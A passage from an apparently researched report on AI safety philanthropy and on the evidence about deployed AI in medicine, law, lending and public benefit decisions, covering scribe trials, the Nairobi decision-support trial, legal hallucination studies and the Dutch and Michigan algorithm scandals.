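The amount donors spent doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind, so it isn't enough to support Sacks's conclusion. People may also distrust AI because of their own experience with it. But the critics are right that much of this money pays for something other than research, so treating an AI safety total as a research budget overestimates spending on research. The Future of Life Institute awarded $1 million in 2025 to HITRECORD, an online media company, and has a programme for people who make videos and other content about AI safety.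 Coefficient has hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

The main figures measure different things, as the table shows.

| Money | Amount | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI work | over $1bn | expected commitments in 2026, some for several years of work |
| Humanity AI | $500m | a five-year pledge by ten foundations |
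| Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others | $1bn | planned spending over 15 years, to build tools |
| Nvidia, for British research on AI agents | $250m | computing power over five years, at a stated value |
| LawZero | C$300m | government backing for one organisation |
| Alignment Project | £27m | total support from many backers |
| British grants for systemic safety | up to £4m | the maximum for 20 projects |

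A commitment can cover more than one year of spending. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. All of this money could count toward the 2026 total, although much of the work will happen later.

Public records and payments can also lag far behind announcements. Coefficient said it had committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. As of the November bulletin, its public database showed only $287 million for the whole year across the two funds that Manifund counts. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments for all its programmes by late September, but had paid out nearly $200 million. Totals based on announcements and totals based on payments could therefore differ by hundreds of millions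 of dollars, even if both are accurate.

Adding the rows together could count some money twice. Schmidt Sciences is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so part of the £27 million may already be in the bulletin. In 2025, Coefficient awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot now makes grants of its own, so some of that money may appear under Coefficient one year and under BlueDot the next.

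The largest gap is probably company spending. AI developers employ safety researchers and give them computing power, but they don't publish comparable budgets for this work. If a hypothetical company spent $1 million a year on each of 100 safety researchers, including computing, its $100 million would exceed the 2025 giving of every funder in the bulletin except Coefficient. Companies that sell AI scribes or lending software also test their products, and their testing budgets are just as hard to find. Coefficient's 72% is a share of listed philanthropy, so its share of all AI safety spending must be lower.

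### Money for regulated workflows

Funding records show fairly clearly that philanthropists who specialise in AI safety give most of their money to work on catastrophic risk. In its main open call for new organisations, the largest of them screens out proposals that don't address such risk. Researchers who study AI scribes, or the use of AI in court filings or loan decisions, can't expect much from these funders, however fast their giving grows.

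Such research may still have substantial funding from other sources. Silva and Oduro counted nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers, although the specialist safety funders have far more to spend than Humanity AI's pooled fund. Universities and research councils must be supporting a great deal of ethics research, and they wouldn't appear on a list of AI philanthropists. They could be supporting a great deal of clinical research on AI tools too.

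A dollar also buys different amounts of research in the two areas. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and salaries that compete for the best people, but the error search by Fox and colleagues needed very little computing. A trial that follows patients for years would cost far more than that search, but a field in which cheap studies can be informative may need less money to answer as many questions.

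The funding figures also leave out protective work that isn't research, such as a bank's checks on its lending model before an inspection.

Applications for the British grants show that researchers want to study deployed systems. The institute received more than 300 applications for its 20 awards, and outside reviewers shortlisted 82. Funding the other 62 at the full £200,000 each would have cost £12.4 million, less than half of the Alignment Project's total. If one in five of those 62 concerned regulated work, as among the winners, funding just these would have added about 12 studies for roughly £2.5 million. The panel may have had good reasons to reject them, and low acceptance rates are common elsewhere in AI safety funding. A $1 million round for AI safety projects on Manifund's grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications. But Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its expansion,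 whereas the British programme for deployed systems has closed to new applicants.

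## AI tools in medicine: what has been studied

It is hard to add up what hospitals and health agencies spend on AI research, but the studies this money funds are easier to find because medical journals publish them. If researchers neglect AI tools in medicine, those journals should contain few studies of them, or few that could detect harm to a patient.

### Thousands of studies, 19 randomised trials

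The evidence usually cited for neglect is a 2024 review in the medical journal JAMA, in which Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies of language models in health care published up to February 2024. Only 5% had tested a model on data from real patients' care. According to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, 95.4% of these studies measured accuracy, 15.8% fairness and 1.2% calibration (whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies). Billing codes and prescriptions each made up 0.2% of the tasks, or about one study each.

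The literature has grown much larger since then. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, more than three a day. Strauss and colleagues' keyword search found about 62 medical papers from eleven leading institutions over a similar period. Of the 4,609 studies, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials, and at least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

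Some of the apparent rise from 5% to 23% may come from differences in method, because Chen and colleagues used language models to help sort the papers and may have defined "real" data differently. But *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of a single specialty, found real patient data in a similar share of studies (45 of 187, or 24%). Another 48 didn't describe their data well enough to tell.

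The 5% figure is therefore probably out of date, although people still repeat it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to a January 2026 report on more than 500 studies. BABL AI's *Clinical AI Enters a New Phase, Stanford–Harvard Report Finds* says those studies come from a review that the January report cites. The numbers match Bedi's so closely that the figure is probably the 2024 finding with a newer date.

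Even a study with real patient data may tell us little about use, since researchers can run a model on old records without any doctor seeing the output. Exam questions have a further weakness, which is that they mostly test whether a model picks the right answer. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark called NOHARM, on which leading models made 11.8 to 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases. About three quarters of these were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. (The benchmark covers general models working on open-ended cases, so its rates don't apply to an AI scribe.)

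AI that reads medical images has a much better trial record than language models. Stanford HAI counts 536 papers from 2025 that reported prospective trials of imaging AI, up from 417 the year before. In a prospective trial, researchers follow new patients instead of reanalysing old scans.

### What the scribe trials measured

Two of the randomised trials of AI scribes mainly studied the effects on doctors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 doctors were assigned to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. With Microsoft's DAX Copilot the reduction was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving on each of those visits may have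 been larger.

Hospitals tend to report bigger benefits. Stanford HAI lists an 83% reduction in "note-writing effort" at Sharp HealthCare and a 24% reduction in documentation time at Northwestern Medicine. The Northwestern figure covers physicians who used the tool in more than half of their visits. Doctors who choose to use a scribe that often are probably the ones it suits, a selection bias that randomisation removes.

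*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the second trial, which the software company did not fund. The trial randomised 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Consultant360 reports that the scribe reduced work exhaustion but didn't significantly increase professional fulfilment.

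Larger non-randomised comparisons also find small time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compares more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who didn't. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multisite study in which users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system for every eight hours of scheduled patients.

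These studies are fairly good evidence on whether scribes save time, but weak evidence on whether the notes are accurate. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was close to "occasionally", but those reports can't include errors the doctors missed.

Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*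 (2026). The comparison slightly favours the clinicians, because doctors normally edit a scribe's draft, and a clinician in a study may write a better note than one with patients waiting.

Patients are at risk from serious errors that remain in a note after the doctor signs it. In the Californian pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have included about 400 such errors. If the 15% of drafts that doctors left unedited were as likely as the rest to contain one, about 60 would have gone into patients' records uncorrected. The number of serious errors in signed notes could be lower than that, because a doctor who spots a serious error will fix it, or higher, because a doctor may edit one sentence and miss the error in the next. The pilot didn't check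 the signed notes, so the actual number is unknown.

Doctors cannot catch some errors in notes written by AI scribes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes, and the other repeated 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, and the scribes repeated eight and ten of these, respectively. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would have no reason to question those parts of the notes.

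Researchers have barely begun to study how the notes affect later care. The review *AI Scribes in Health Care* calls the effect on clinical outcomes a major unexamined area. One study, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), comes closer by comparing how doctors recorded and treated psychiatric symptoms with and without a scribe.

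### One tool in Nairobi, studied twice

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Each time an officer finishes a field in a patient's record, such as the diagnosis, Penda's tool, AI Consult, automatically sends the record so far to a language model. A green response means no concern, and a yellow one is optional reading. The officer has to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing, but still makes the decision.

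Penda first tested the tool with OpenAI, which made the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a rollout to half of Penda's clinicians, after which independent physicians checked a sample of the records for errors. A team led from Kenya's main medical research institute then ran a randomised trial in the same network, published as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

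| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians |
| Effect on records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher, of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
| Effect on patients | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% without the tool | Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2%, against 2.0% without the tool |

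Neither difference in the last row was statistically significant. Both studies found better records and no clear change in patients.

One explanation is that the trial was too small. Raw failure rates were slightly lower in the control group, but the team randomised clinicians rather than patients, which left the two groups unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it; at another, the split was 90 to 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (plausible range: 45% lower to 8% higher). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

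A standard formula shows how large a trial would have to be to settle the matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the tool cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each arm, or 21,600 in total, to detect the difference. That is more than twice the size of this trial, and randomising by clinician would increase the number further.

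The other explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. For example, it shows a red alert when vital signs are missing, which prompts officers to write fuller notes. Physicians who judge care by reading notes will tend to rate fuller notes higher. The trial found no difference in antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure, both of which better decisions might have changed. Counting errors in records is a much better measure than an exam score, but it still doesn't directly measure patients' health.

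An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Too little trust seems to have been a bigger problem in these clinics than automation bias, the over-reliance that people usually worry about with such tools.

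Some hospital systems do report effects on survival. Stanford HAI says that sepsis deaths fell by 18.7% after 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals adopted one warning system, and by 17% after UC San Diego Health adopted another. These tools evidently did better than the Epic one that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, although deaths can also fall during a rollout because staff pay more attention to sepsis.

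### Skill and attention over time

A tool can also change the people who use it. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen to help the doctor find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Colorectal Cancer* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate (the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma) by 20%.

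Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how doctors who have used AI perform without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The study involved 19 experienced endoscopists, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that found no other direct evidence of lost skill. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since taken up the question in a prospective trial with doctors of different levels of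 experience.

A rough calculation shows why the answer matters for policy. Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the same doctors' rate falls to 22.4% whenever it is off. A centre would then need to use AI in just over half of its examinations to find as many adenomas as it did before buying the system. A centre that always used AI would find considerably more, at least until the system failed. These figures come from different settings, so the break-even point is only illustrative.

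The 28 trials don't show whether the extra detection prevents deaths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody has followed patients for long enough to find out. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures.

For AI scribes, the equivalent worry is that doctors gradually stop checking the drafts. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British GPs who use scribes. Of these, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 16% said they correct 10% of it or less. A single survey can't show whether doctors check less carefully after a year of use, and Taylor and colleagues' pilot and the Los Angeles trial each lasted only two months. In the pilot, doctors' average edits ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of a draft's words, so a hospital that tracked only its overall average could easily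 miss a doctor who had stopped reading the drafts.

Model updates make long studies harder. Penda designed AI Consult so that the model could be replaced, and the first study tested it with GPT-4o, which was already old by the time the randomised trial came out. A hospital that installs such a tool today will be relying on evidence about a different model. Researchers can at least check for changes during a trial, as the Wisconsin team did. Consultant360 reports that they saw no drift in the software's performance.

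### What counts as a medical device

Regulators could require some of the missing evidence, but only for products they regulate. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes administrative software, as well as software that advises clinicians if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can review the basis for its advice. A scribe that only drafts notes is therefore generally exempt. A tool like AI Consult, which gives a reason with each alert, might be exempt too.

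British and EU law has no exemption as broad as the American one for advice that a clinician can check, so the same decision support tool can be a medical device in the EU but not in the US. The result for scribes is closer to the American one. The MHRA's July decision excludes tools that only transcribe or summarise, and in the EU a scribe's status depends on the purpose its maker gives it. A scribe that starts suggesting diagnoses would normally become a device in both the UK and the EU.

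By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices, 77% of them for radiology, according to Stanford HAI. Most AI devices are authorised through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and usually doesn't need a new clinical trial. Stanford HAI cites an analysis of the 1,016 authorisations up to the end of 2024. Among devices with any clinical study, 2.4% had data from a randomised trial, which is at most 24 devices.

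In the US, device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions after authorisation. They need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA approved a plan for such changes in advance. About 10% of clearances in 2025 included such a plan. EU law goes further by requiring makers to collect data on how a device performs in use, and to write regular safety reports for all but the lowest-risk devices. Great Britain strengthened its monitoring rules in June 2025. The EU's AI Act is due to add more duties for many AI devices.

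Incident reporting works best when a failure is obvious. If an AI scan reader stops working, the hospital will notice, but a missed tumour may look like an ordinary human oversight, and a sentence missing from a note leaves no trace. Makers of AI scribes that fall outside the device rules have no such reporting duties.

### Insurers' use of AI

Software that helps an insurer refuse to pay for care isn't a medical device, because it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone, but it can affect a patient as much as a wrong diagnosis. In 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care for elderly patients against their doctors' advice. The company says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions.

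The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the true rate of wrongful refusals could be much lower than 90%, although people have quoted that figure as the tool's error rate. The true rate could also be high, and only the insurer has the records needed to find out. A proper study would have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals and would follow what happened to the patients.

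The reviews of medical AI count evaluations of language models in clinical medicine, so we can learn little from them about nH Predict, a prediction tool that an insurer runs. Regulation has moved faster than the research. American regulators have told private Medicare plans not to rely on an algorithm alone when they decide whether care is necessary, and since 2025 California has required a qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse care on those grounds.

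### Mostly the wrong measures

Medicine is a counterexample to any general claim that researchers ignore deployed AI. Researchers have run hundreds of prospective trials of imaging tools, which critics who rely on computer science papers will miss. Insurers' tools come closest to being unstudied, at least in public. Research on language models, including scribes, falls short mostly in what it measures. Researchers have published thousands of papers on accuracy and several good studies of doctors' time, but very few studies that could show whether patients were worse off.

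Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models and called the evidence highly uncertain. They want trials in real clinics that focus first on safety and errors. The Nairobi trial shows that such trials are feasible. It enrolled its patients in under three months and followed up more than 9,000 of them two weeks later, which was surely harder. The clinics had far less money than the hospitals that buy AI scribes, and the model cost about four cents per patient.

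## AI tools in law, finance and public decisions: what has been studied

Trials like the one in Nairobi are rare outside medicine. Most of the evidence about AI in law, finance and public agencies comes from product tests by outsiders, court records, and investigations begun after something went wrong. Law has the best public record of errors, mainly because court filings are public and anyone with a legal database can show that a cited case doesn't exist.

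### Testing legal research tools

Legal publishers sell research assistants built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using cases and statutes found by a search. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) by putting 202 questions to three commercial products. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't later select ones that made the products look bad.

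Of the 202 legal questions, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about law that varies by place or had recently changed, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote a court opinion. The other 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support the claim, even if the source was a real case. For example, Lexis+ AI was asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it described a real case that another judge had decided.

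| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

"Incomplete" means the product refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was low largely because so many of its responses were incomplete. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three products.

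Many of the errors would be hard for a busy lawyer to notice. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided. It also stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, perhaps because the software removed citations that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. Without the citation, a lawyer would have more trouble finding out that the case had been overruled.

The researchers marked the answers by hand, and another marker who hadn't seen their labels agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 (a kappa of 0.77). The bigger problem is that the tests date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its product that spring. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still gave 17–33% as the error rate of legal research tools, much as people still repeat the 5% figure in medicine.

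A newer study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), examined eight research systems answering questions on EU data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The best system, which used GPT-5, had a rate of 20% on data protection and 8% on the civil code. On a stricter measure, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, the same system's rate on the civil code was 17%. A stricter measure should not give a higher rate than a looser one, so the two may have used different reference texts, and the exact figures should be treated with caution.

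Newer models don't always invent fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of the model behind free ChatGPT. About 25% of citations were false with early versions, 1.2% with a mid-2024 version and 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The count leaves out real cases cited for points they don't support, and it ends in late 2025.

### What reaches the courts

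The best-known record of AI hallucinations in court cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, according to an analysis by the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026). *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives a figure of more than 2,293, probably from a later count.

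Of the 2,184 entries, 1,492 come from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of those and lawyers for 587. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Most don't identify the AI tool. In the 117 that do, ChatGPT appears most often, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number of new cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have started checking AI output, or models may have improved. Judges may also have stopped writing decisions about an error that no longer surprises them, which would reduce the number of new cases in the database. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the database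 depends on contributors, so it isn't a complete list.

Judges make these mistakes too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an October 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge. The judge's order, drafted with AI, had cited a nonexistent decision and quoted people who didn't exist.

Courts and bar associations have mostly responded by telling people to check AI output. The American Bar Association said in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's limits and verify its output as much as the tool and task require. New York adopted a model rule, effective in June 2026, that individual judges may impose. It makes anyone who files a document responsible for ensuring that it contains no fictitious cases or statutes, and their signature certifies that they reviewed it. California requires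 its courts to have policies on generative AI, and its State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

Checking that a case exists takes minutes, but finding out whether an AI tool has reversed the case's meaning requires reading it, and an instruction to verify doesn't specify how much reading is enough. Williams describes a law firm where a lawyer filed invented material despite a written policy of independent verification. He argues that New York's rules depend on evidence that nobody has produced, such as error rates for each task, and leave legal aid offices and trial judges to work it out for themselves.

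### Errors that nobody catches

Charlotin's database records some of the failures that people noticed, so it can't show how many false citations go unnoticed. Studies such as the one by Magesh and colleagues measure how often a tool fails, but Williams found no body of evidence on how often people detect legal AI's errors. To measure that, a researcher would have to follow a set of AI drafts through lawyers' review and see which errors remained. Omissions are even harder to detect than false citations, because a reader can find a missing precedent only by doing the research again.

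Researchers could adapt a method from scientific publishing to estimate the number of invented citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counted references that matched no known publication, and used the rate from before language models as a baseline for ordinary mistakes. The excess over that baseline in later papers is an estimate of invented references, including those that no editor noticed. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports this estimate as about 146,932 in 2025 across four large collections of papers.

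Researchers have used a similar baseline on court filings to measure AI use rather than error. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that AI helped write 13.9% of recent federal complaints by people without lawyers. The estimate covers only certain kinds of case and excludes complaints on standard forms. Courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints flagged as AI-written, but this doesn't show that AI made them worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use it.

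A citation study of this kind would need a baseline error rate from before language models, because Liu and colleagues' automated checker also found errors in briefs from that period. It would also need people to check the tool's warnings. Using GPT-5, the checker caught 84% of planted errors, but its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55%. These figures imply that about six in ten warnings were false alarms. Some failures occurred because the checker could not access subscription-only legal data.

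### Invented applicants and real loans

Finance has no equivalent of public court files, so researchers studying how language models would treat loan applicants usually have to invent the applicants. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), models acting as loan officers quoted mortgage rates for applications that stated the applicant's race. When the applications also gave income, credit score and other financial details, four of the five models showed a larger racial gap than an earlier study had found in real lending after similar adjustments. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans, and concluded that a model can be biased internally even when its decisions look fair.

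These experiments show what a model might do if a bank used it in this way, and the results depend a lot on the prompt. Records of real lending are much harder to get. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender, which used an ordinary statistical underwriting model, not a chatbot. Loans to Black borrowers and to men earned lower profits than loans to others, which suggests that these groups got relatively favourable prices. The model had underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women.

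This result is the opposite of what the experiments suggest about race, although one lender can't represent the whole industry. Profits on loans also can't show how the lender treated the people it turned down. Coots and colleagues show that including race and gender in the model would correct its errors, but lenders leave them out because of fair lending law.

The evidence on financial advice is thinner. In 2023 Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich gave GPT-4 descriptions of investors and found that the historical performance of its suggested portfolios was about as good as a professional benchmark's. The portfolios held too much in domestic shares and barely changed with how long the person planned to invest. Such a study can't show whether real customers would describe their situation properly or follow the advice. In compliance work, such as checking customers against sanctions lists, banks know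 how many alerts proved false but rarely have a reason to tell anyone except their regulator.

US law requires lenders to give people they refuse the specific main reasons. With a traditional scorecard, a lender can work out which factors lost the applicant the most points. A language model, however, can write a convincing reason that had no influence on the decision, such as a short credit history when the applicant's postcode led to the refusal. The applicant might then spend a year fixing the wrong problem. To check for this, researchers would need to compare the stated reasons with what actually changes the decision, which is much easier with access to the lender's system.

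### Validating a model that changes

Banks have been checking models for longer than hospitals or law firms have. Under American guidance from 2011, people independent of a model's developers should examine its logic and data, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. This approach suits a credit scorecard that stays the same until the bank changes it.

The 2011 approach is poorly suited to a vendor's language model. Suppose a bank uses one to draft refusal letters, and its validators find in January that 2% of letters give a wrong reason. In March the vendor replaces the underlying model. By the formula used above for the Nairobi trial, the bank would need to check about 3,800 letters from each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 3%. At five minutes a letter, checking the new batch would take more than 300 hours, and the vendor might change the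 model again before the team finished. The bank could rerun its old test cases and check only the answers that changed, but with free text the wording of almost every answer may change. It could also ask to stay on a fixed version until the vendor withdraws it. Either way, its validators cannot inspect the training data, which the 2011 approach more or less assumed they could do.

American regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves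 many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the rest themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers vendors that modify their models, contractual responsibility for errors, and records good enough to reconstruct what an AI agent did. The framework creates no new requirements, but CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners already wanted banks to map their use of AI in lending, customer checks and sanctions screening.

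In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, treats AI as part of model risk. Since May 2024 it has applied model risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, and it expects them to manage the risks of vendors' models too. The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects customers, has relied on its general rules instead of writing special ones for AI. More recently, supervisors' concern has shifted toward cyberattacks and runaway AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

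### From a risk score to an appeal

A government agency can use AI on people who didn't ask for it and can't choose another agency. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how long an error can last when people are in that position.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for risk. Officials manually checked the claims with the highest scores, but they couldn't see why a claim had scored highly. The model also used whether the claimant had Dutch nationality as an input, which the country's data protection authority later found to be unlawful discrimination. If an official found a missing document or an unpaid contribution, the tax authority could demand back the whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros.

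Parents could object to the tax authority, then go to court, then appeal to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases. Appeals did little good for years because the Council accepted that even a small fault could cost a family the full benefit. It changed its interpretation in October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Officials also targeted families through investigations of childcare agencies, and the harsh repayment rule would have hurt people however the authority had selected them, so the model wasn't the only cause. But an appeal about missing paperwork gave a parent no way to challenge the model's score that had started the check.

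As in the nH Predict lawsuit, appeals are a poor measure of error because most people don't make them. Rechecking a large set of decisions is a better one. In Michigan, software called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, in many cases without any human review. Some never saw the accusation because it went to an online account they had stopped using. When the state later rechecked 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed about 93%. MiDAS followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but the same kind of recheck would work for an AI system.

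Outsiders have produced some of the best audits. Rotterdam gave journalists at Lighthouse Reports the model it had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. With WIRED, they showed in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. The Markup compared 23,631 crime predictions made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes, and fewer than 1% matched. The British Home Office, by contrast, never published an error rate for a visa-sorting tool that used applicants' nationality. It withdrew the tool in 2020, before a court could hear a challenge to it, and introduced a new process.

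### Europe's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act would routinely require some of this evidence. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding on public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, and several uses in policing, immigration and the courts. The list covers tools that help judges interpret the law, but not research tools for lawyers. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Public bodies and lenders will have to assess the effect on people's rights before they use one.

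These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would turn the law into practical steps. The postponement also covers the rules that define a high-risk system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's requirement to report serious incidents with high-risk systems will therefore have little practical effect before the new dates.

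### Who finds out

The three fields differ more in who can see an error than in how much AI they use.

| | Law | Finance | Public decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where errors surface | Court filings, when a judge or opponent checks a source | Inside the bank, or in a customer's complaint | Appeals, lawsuits and later investigations |
| Who must report them | The lawyer must correct a false statement to the court | The lender must give the applicant reasons and answer its supervisor's questions | Varies by country; EU duties are postponed |
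| Who publishes | Courts, Charlotin, university researchers | A few academics, mostly using invented applicants | Journalists, auditors, data protection authorities and courts |

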